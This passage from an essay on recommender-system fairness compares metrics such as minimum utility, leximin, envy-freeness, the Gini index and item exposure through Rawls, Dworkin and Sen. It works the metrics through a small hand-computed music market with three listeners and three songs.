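One of Michelson's own examples supports using the minimum as a metric. Pricing algorithms may learn to keep prices high for all customers without any agreement between firms. Group comparisons and envy tests would both miss this harm because it affects everyone, but the lowest utility would fall.

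Lundgard objects to the measure. In 1979 the economist Amartya Sen argued that Rawls was wrong to count resources, because people differ in what they can do with them. Sen and other "capability" theorists would instead measure what people are able to do and be. Lundgard argues that the measures common in machine learning resemble resources and so have the same bias against people with disabilities.

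The criticism fits exposure well, since exposure is something a platform hands out. User utility is supposed to reflect what each person values, but it can hide the same disadvantage. Suppose Ann and Ben have the same skills and receive the same list of ten jobs, but Ann uses a wheelchair and seven of the workplaces have steps and no lift. If the system predicts relevance from skills alone, their scores are equal. If it learns from Ann's clicks that only three jobs suit her and puts those at the top, her NDCG is a perfect 1. That score reflects her needs, but it hides how few options she has because NDCG divides by the score of her best possible list.

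### Could a platform belong to the basic structure?

Rawls declined to draw sharp boundaries around the basic structure, because later circumstances might call for different ones. A job or housing platform that handled nearly all the vacancies in a region would have some of the features that led him to single out basic institutions. It would affect people's prospects over many years, and they could hardly leave it without leaving the market. The jobs it showed teenagers might help shape their ambitions.

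There are also reasons to treat even a dominant platform as an association. People do not join it at birth, it lacks the coercive power of a state, and a government can regulate it or break it up. On this view, competition law and housing law belong to the basic structure, and the platform operates within them. The legal article *On Rawlsian Contractualism and the Private Law* describes a once nearly universal view that Rawls's two principles do not apply to private law, which includes contract and tort. Anyone who accepted that view would find it hard to apply the principles to a company's ranking software.

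The case for including a platform in Rawls's basic structure is strongest if it has no real rivals and the law does not regulate its ranking rules, since those rules then help to determine who gets work or a home. But including it would not justify maximizing the lowest list score, because both of Rawls's principles would apply to the platform together with schools, taxes and the rest of the economy. The main test of a job site would be whether equally able and willing people from rich and poor families had the same prospects.

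A housing site could improve its lowest score while making the worst-off class worse off. Suppose poor families have the lowest relevance score and click mostly on cheap flats in districts with weak schools. Showing them more of these flats would raise that score but might reduce their children's lifetime prospects, which are what Rawls wanted to compare.

### Equal claims and one's own preferences

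Envy-freeness also depends on the setting in which Foley and Varian used it, an economy where people have equal claims to scarce goods. If Ann prefers Ben's share but Ben has a stronger claim, the division may still be fair.

Ronald Dworkin's 1981 thought experiment makes these assumptions explicit. Shipwreck survivors reach an uninhabited island where nobody owns anything. Each gets the same number of clamshells and uses them to bid for the island's resources. The auction ends when nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own, a condition Dworkin called the envy test.

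Dworkin did not think the envy test was enough without the auction. Someone dividing the island's resources might trade them all for plovers' eggs and old claret, then give each survivor an identical portion. No one would envy anyone, but a survivor who hated both could fairly complain. The auction addresses this complaint because that survivor's bids influence which bundles are available. A recommender has no equivalent to the auction. An audit can show whether Ann prefers Ben's recommendations to her own, but it gives her no influence over what the system offers everyone.

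Dworkin also applied the test to people's work and resources over their lives. If Ben earns more because he works long hours, Ann envies him by this test only if she would take the hours along with the money. Comparing only the lists leaves out what users did to get them. Ben may get better recommendations because he has spent an hour rating films or has agreed to let the system track him, and Ann may not want his list if she has to do the same.

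Good recommendations are usually not scarce, so when Ann prefers Ben's songs to her own, her complaint is that the platform could easily have served her better. Her complaint would be just as strong if Ben did not exist, so her envy is no longer a sign that one person has received too much of a shared supply.

Jobs are scarce, but the formula may not measure envy over them correctly. Suppose an employer with one vacancy picks at random among the people who see the advertisement, and only Ben sees it. If Ann and Ben swapped lists, her chance of getting the job would rise from 0 to 1. In an audit like Do and colleagues', Ann sees Ben's recommendations while Ben continues to see them too, so her chance rises only to 0.5 and the audit would measure half of her envy.

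The test also treats a person's preferences as independent of the system being evaluated. Suppose Ann values jazz at 0.9 and folk at 0.5, and the platform plays her only folk. At first she envies Ben, who gets jazz. After a year of folk she values it at 0.8 and jazz at 0.6, and her envy is gone. The platform has removed it by changing her tastes, while its recommendations stayed the same. Whether this wrongs her depends on how her tastes changed, since people also learn to love unfamiliar music in ways they welcome. Wang and colleagues list broader horizons among the possible benefits of fair recommendation, but a test based on Ann's present preferences could count recommendations that broaden her tastes as a loss.

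Rawls had a similar problem in mind when he observed that institutions shape people's wants as well as satisfying them, which was one of his reasons for starting with the basic structure of society. Counting primary goods also made his comparisons less dependent on wants that the institutions had produced. User utility depends directly on those wants, so a worst-user score can also improve because people have come to expect less.

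### "Envy" within a family

"Least misery" scores a family's shared list of films by the satisfaction of the least satisfied family member, so it is a true minimum. Calling this case Rawlsian is odd, though, because Rawls said that the difference principle does not govern a family's internal decisions.

The meaning of "envy" changes more in "m-envy-freeness", the group metric that Serbos and colleagues proposed in 2017, which compares different people's ratings of the same item. Let $r(u,i)$ be the rating that member $u$ of group $G$ gives item $i$. A package $P$ is m-envy-free for $u$ if

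$$\big|\{i \in P : r(u,i) \text{ is in the top } \Delta\% \text{ of } \{r(v,i) : v \in G\}\}\big| \ge m$$

Ann must therefore be among the people who like an item most, and this must hold for at least $m$ items. The package's score is the share of members who meet this condition.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo will watch three films together. If $m$ is 1 and only the top third of the group counts, each person needs one film that they like more than the others do.

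| | Ann's ratings | Ben's ratings | Cleo's ratings | Lowest total | Members free of "m-envy" | Members free of envy in the economists' sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package 1 | 3, 1, 1 | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 3 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Package 2 | 10, 10, 10 | 9, 9, 8 | 9, 8, 9 | 26 | 33% | 100% |

Everyone likes every film in the second package far more than any film in the first. Yet Ben and Cleo count as envious there, because Ann likes the films even more than they do. If her ratings fell to 7, they would no longer count as envious, even though nothing had changed for them. Least misery ranks the packages correctly if the family's ratings are comparable.

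The definition reflects a reasonable idea, that each member should have some films chosen with them in mind. Serbos and colleagues' other criterion, m-proportionality, expresses this idea better because it doesn't depend on how much the other members like the films. It requires the package to contain at least $m$ items that rank high among a member's own preferences.

### What the affected people think

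Opinion research can test whether users and providers share the principles that researchers attribute to them. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* found support for envy-freeness, but this is weaker evidence about playlists than about divided goods, because someone who wants an inheritance divided without envy may not mind what other listeners hear. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* found little such data on providers in 2021.

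How much such opinions should count depends on the theory. Lundgard recommends choosing measures through a participatory and democratic process, which would give the people affected a direct say. Rawls's veil of ignorance is meant to stop people from choosing with their own position in mind, but people answering a survey know their position. A star with millions of plays and an artist the system never recommends each have an interest in the metric that favors them. It would be closer to Rawls's test to have both choose a rule before they learn which of the two they will be.

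## One small market scored by every metric

Whatever their philosophical standing, the metrics are formulas, and a market with three listeners and three songs is small enough to compute all of them by hand. Each listener has one slot, and the relevance scores are true:

| | Song w | Song x | Song y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cleo | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

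System 1 plays everyone their favorite, so Ann and Ben hear w and Cleo hears y. System 2 plays w to Ann, x to Ben and y to Cleo. System 3 plays x to all three. System 4 tosses a fair coin between x and y for Ann, does the same for Ben, and plays y to Cleo.

### The scores

Most of the scores take one line of arithmetic, but the two envy metrics take longer. For user envy, each listener compares their own song with each of the other two listeners' songs, which makes six comparisons. Under system 2 the average is

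$$\frac{1}{6}\Big[\underbrace{\max(0.6-0.9,0)+\max(0.2-0.9,0)}_{\text{Ann}}+\underbrace{\max(0.8-0.5,0)+\max(0.3-0.5,0)}_{\text{Ben}}+\underbrace{\max(0.1-0.4,0)+\max(0.2-0.4,0)}_{\text{Cleo}}\Big]=\frac{0.3}{6}=0.05$$

Only Ben envies anyone, because he would rather have Ann's song. This follows the definition of envy in Wang and colleagues' survey, which uses unnormalized relevance. Under Patro and colleagues' normalized version, Ben's envy would be 0.375 and the average 0.06.

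Item envy works the other way round. The table shows the impact each song would have in each song's slots under system 1.

| | In w's slots (Ann and Ben) | In x's slots (none) | In y's slot (Cleo) | Largest envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song w | 1.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Song x | 1.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Song y | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Song x has an impact of 0 and would have 1.1 in w's place. Song y has an impact of 0.4 and would have 0.5 in w's place. Saito and Joachims' mean max envy is therefore (0 + 1.1 + 0.1)/3, or 0.40.

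These are the results for all four systems. Higher is better in the first three rows and for exposure, and lower is better for envy and the Gini index.

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean utility | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Lowest utility | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Lowest normalized utility | 1 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Place by leximin | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 3rd |
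| Average user envy | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Gini index of user utility | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Least expected item exposure | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean max item envy | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.38 |

Each system has the best score, alone or tied, on at least one metric.

### Where the metrics disagree

System 3 has no user envy, yet the worst-off listener does worse under it than under any other system. Cleo gets 0.2 from x and would get 0.4 from y, but no one else hears y, so she has no one to envy. System 2 is the only one of the four with a positive envy score, and it gives Ann and Cleo their favorites.

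The lowest utility is 0.4 under systems 1, 2 and 4 because all three play Cleo her favorite song, which is worth only 0.4 to her. No other song in the catalogue would raise that minimum. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest utilities, which are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. The ties that Diaz found in real evaluations arose instead among users who got nothing.

Normalizing changes who counts as worst off. Under system 2, Cleo has the lowest raw utility, but her 0.4 is the most the catalogue can offer her. Ben has 0.5 out of a possible 0.8, a score of 0.625, so he is the worst-off listener by Greenwood and colleagues' measure. Normalizing also reverses the order of systems 3 and 4, because Cleo's 0.2 under system 3 is half of her best, while Ann's 0.4 under system 4 is only 44% of hers.

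The Gini index is best for system 4, which has the lowest mean. This is the levelling down that Do and colleagues warn about. Cleo can't rise above 0.4, so the other two must come down to that level, and the total falls from 2.1 under system 1 to 1.2 with no gain for Cleo. Equal utility also doesn't rule out envy. Suppose Ann heard w two-sevenths of the time, Ben heard it a fifth of the time, and both otherwise heard y. Everyone would still have 0.4, but Ben would envy Ann because her policy would give him 0.44.

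System 2 scores better on both item metrics. Song x is a good second choice for Ann and Ben, but it is nobody's favorite, so system 1 never plays it. Metrics based only on users cannot reflect this omission, because it makes no listener worse off. System 2 plays every song once, and only Ben is worse off than under system 1.

The two item metrics differ on the other three systems. Least exposure is zero under all three, while item envy ranges from 0.38 to 0.90. Systems 1 and 4 each show one song twice, another once and the third never. System 4 never shows w, the song with the highest total relevance, but has slightly less item envy than system 1. This is because w would gain most under system 4 by taking y's slots, and one of those is Cleo's, where w is worth only 0.1. Under system 1, x could take both Ann's slot and Ben's.

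### A better system than the item metrics' favorite

System 2 is the best of the four for the songs, but a change improves it. A coin toss now decides whether Ann hears w and Ben hears x, or Ann hears x and Ben hears w, while Cleo keeps y. Each song still has one showing. Ann's expected utility is now 0.75 and Ben's is 0.65.

| | System 2 | With the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean utility | 0.60 | 0.60 |
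| Lowest utility | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lowest normalized utility | 0.625 | 0.81 |
| Average user envy | 0.05 | 0 |
| Gini index of user utility | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Least expected item exposure | 1 | 1 |
| Mean max item envy | 0.03 | 0 |

The coin toss does at least as well as system 2 on every metric and better under leximin. The mean is unchanged because Ann and Ben each gain 0.3 from hearing w instead of x. System 2 is unfair by the standard of *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, because its generalized Lorenz curve for users is 0.4, 0.9, 1.8, while the coin toss gives 0.4, 1.05, 1.8 and leaves each song's exposure unchanged.

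Ann could still object, because she drops from 0.9 to 0.75. If the platform tosses the coin once and keeps the result, the loser will envy the winner just as Ben did. The equality holds only on average, so it is more meaningful if the platform tosses again for every session.

The remaining choice is between the coin toss and system 1. Ann and Ben each lose 0.15 if x gets an audience. Every user metric except the Gini index ranks system 1 at least as high as the coin toss, while both item metrics rank the coin toss higher. The facts about the market don't determine whether users or items should count for more.

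### Whose numbers can be compared

Suppose Cleo rates cautiously, and her scores should all be three times as high. Tripling them doesn't change anyone's preferences or recommendations, but it does change several comparisons between systems 3 and 4.

| | System 3, original | System 4, original | System 3, rescaled | System 4, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean utility | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
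| Lowest utility | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Gini index | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Lowest normalized utility | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Average user envy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change reverses the conclusions drawn from the mean, the minimum and the Gini index. The mean and the minimum still lead to opposite conclusions.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, maximin requires comparing people's levels of welfare, while the utilitarian sum requires comparing only the sizes of their gains and losses. For example, adding 0.4 to all of Cleo's scores raises every system's mean by the same 0.13, so the ranking by mean doesn't change. But the lowest utility becomes 0.5 under system 3 and 0.4 under system 4, which reverses their order under maximin.

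Replacing every listener's utility with its logarithm changes how the mean ranks the systems, but not how the minimum does, because the worst-off listener remains the worst-off. The mean now ranks system 4 above system 3. Its sum of logarithms is higher because the product of its utilities is 0.064, compared with 0.060 for system 3. An evaluator who uses the mean of the original utilities therefore needs a reason to think that a step from 0.2 to 0.4 matters as much as a step from 0.4 to 0.6.

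Counting the people below a threshold needs less information than either, because the evaluator only has to know which side of the threshold each person is on. With the threshold at 0.3, only Cleo falls below it under system 3, and nobody does under the other systems. FairRec's share of satisfied providers is a count of this kind, although its threshold is a number of showings.

Tripling Cleo's scores doesn't change her normalized utility, because her best possible score triples too. But adding a song that nobody hears can change it. Suppose the catalogue gains a fourth song, worth 0.8 to Cleo and nothing to the others, and no system plays it. Cleo's score falls from 0.5 to 0.25 under system 3 and from 1 to 0.5 under system 4, where Ann's 0.44 remains the lowest. System 4 now ranks above system 3, though every listener hears the same songs as before. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* argues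 that letting such "irrelevant" options affect a ranking is itself a way of comparing people.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a moral objection to measuring people against their own best outcome. It may be unfair to treat someone who is content with cheap food as no better off than someone who is satisfied only by caviar. The objection has less force for songs than for jobs or flats, since a platform can usually play one song as cheaply as another.

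Although item envy is between songs, it has the same problem because it adds up relevance across listeners. When Cleo's scores triple, item envy falls from 0.40 to 0.37 under system 1 and rises from 0.38 to 0.58 under system 4. It even appears in the coin-toss system, where song x has an impact of 0.55 and would now have 0.6 in Cleo's slot. Tripling her scores doesn't change whether one listener envies another.

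### What an evaluator has to know

This example gives all nine relevance scores, but a real evaluator would have to obtain them. Calculating system 1's exposure score requires none of them. The mean, the minimum, leximin and the Gini index require three, one for the song each listener heard, and the platform can collect these from its ordinary records.

Measuring user envy requires six opinions, because the evaluator must also know what Ann and Ben think of y and what Cleo thinks of w. An auditor can find this out by playing them those songs. Normalized utility and item envy require all nine opinions, including all three listeners' opinions of x, a song none of them heard.

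Errors in the estimated value of x therefore affect some metrics and not others. If Ben would really value x at 1, System 1 still has no user envy, because no listener receives x. But its lowest normalized utility falls from 1 to 0.8, because Ben does not receive his favorite, and its mean max item envy rises from 0.40 to 0.57.

### The metrics by property

The Pareto column in the next table concerns gains to listeners, not to songs. The last column gives an outcome that can occur in this market when the score is the best achievable.

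| Metric | What it compares between people | Scores needed for system 1 | Can rescaling one user's scores change the ranking? | Pareto property | The best score permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean utility | gains and losses | 3 | yes | yes | no audience for x |
| Lowest utility | levels | 3 | yes | no | Ann and Ben held down to 0.4 |
| Leximin | levels | 3 | yes | yes | no audience for x |
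| Lowest normalized utility | shares of each person's best | 9 | no | no | no audience for x |
| Envy-freeness among users, yes or no | nothing | 6 | no | no | y for everyone |
| Average user envy | sizes of envy | 6 | yes | no | y for everyone |
| Gini index of user utility | levels, relative to the mean | 3 | yes | no | 0.4 for everyone |
| Least item exposure | numbers of showings | 0 | no | no | every song played to the wrong listener |
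| Mean max item envy | relevance, added across listeners | 9 | yes | no | songs played at random |

In some of these failures, the metric only stays the same. Moving from system 4 to system 1 helps Ann and Ben without hurting Cleo, but the lowest utility stays at 0.4. Other metrics get worse when people gain. The same move raises the Gini index from 0 to 0.16. If system 3 played w to Ann instead of x, she would gain 0.3 and nobody would lose, but average user envy would rise from 0 to 0.05 because Ben would prefer her song to his own.

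Item envy can increase even when every item's impact rises. If the platform chose a song at random for each listener, the impacts of w, x and y would be 0.60, 0.43 and 0.30, and there would be no item envy. Under system 2, the impacts are 0.90, 0.50 and 0.40, and mean max envy is 0.03.

Random choice also gives every song an expected exposure of 1 and leaves no listener envious. It therefore scores perfectly on both item metrics and on user envy, but its mean utility is only 0.44. Playing y to Ann, x to Ben and w to Cleo also gives each song an exposure of 1, but the mean utility is even lower at 0.27, less than half that of system 2, which gives the songs the same exposure.

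### Matching a metric to a question

The mean measures how much the listeners get out of the service overall. The lowest utility measures how badly off the worst-served listener is, and it shows the harm in system 3 that the envy test misses. When systems tie on lowest utility, as three do here, leximin can be used to check whether any better-served listener is being held back for no reason.

Lowest normalized utility has a narrower use. When listeners give something up under a rule meant to benefit the songs, this metric identifies who has lost the largest share of what they could have had. In system 2 that is Ben, although Cleo gets less from the service.

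A user envy test checks whether a user would prefer recommendations that the platform is already giving someone else. A positive result points to a specific repair, such as letting Ben hear w. The Gini index measures how unequal the listeners are but not how well they do, so it should be reported with the mean.

For the songs' creators, least exposure shows whether the system has excluded any of them. Item envy is the metric to use when it matters who hears a song as well as how many people do, because it shows whether the song would reach more receptive listeners in another song's slots.
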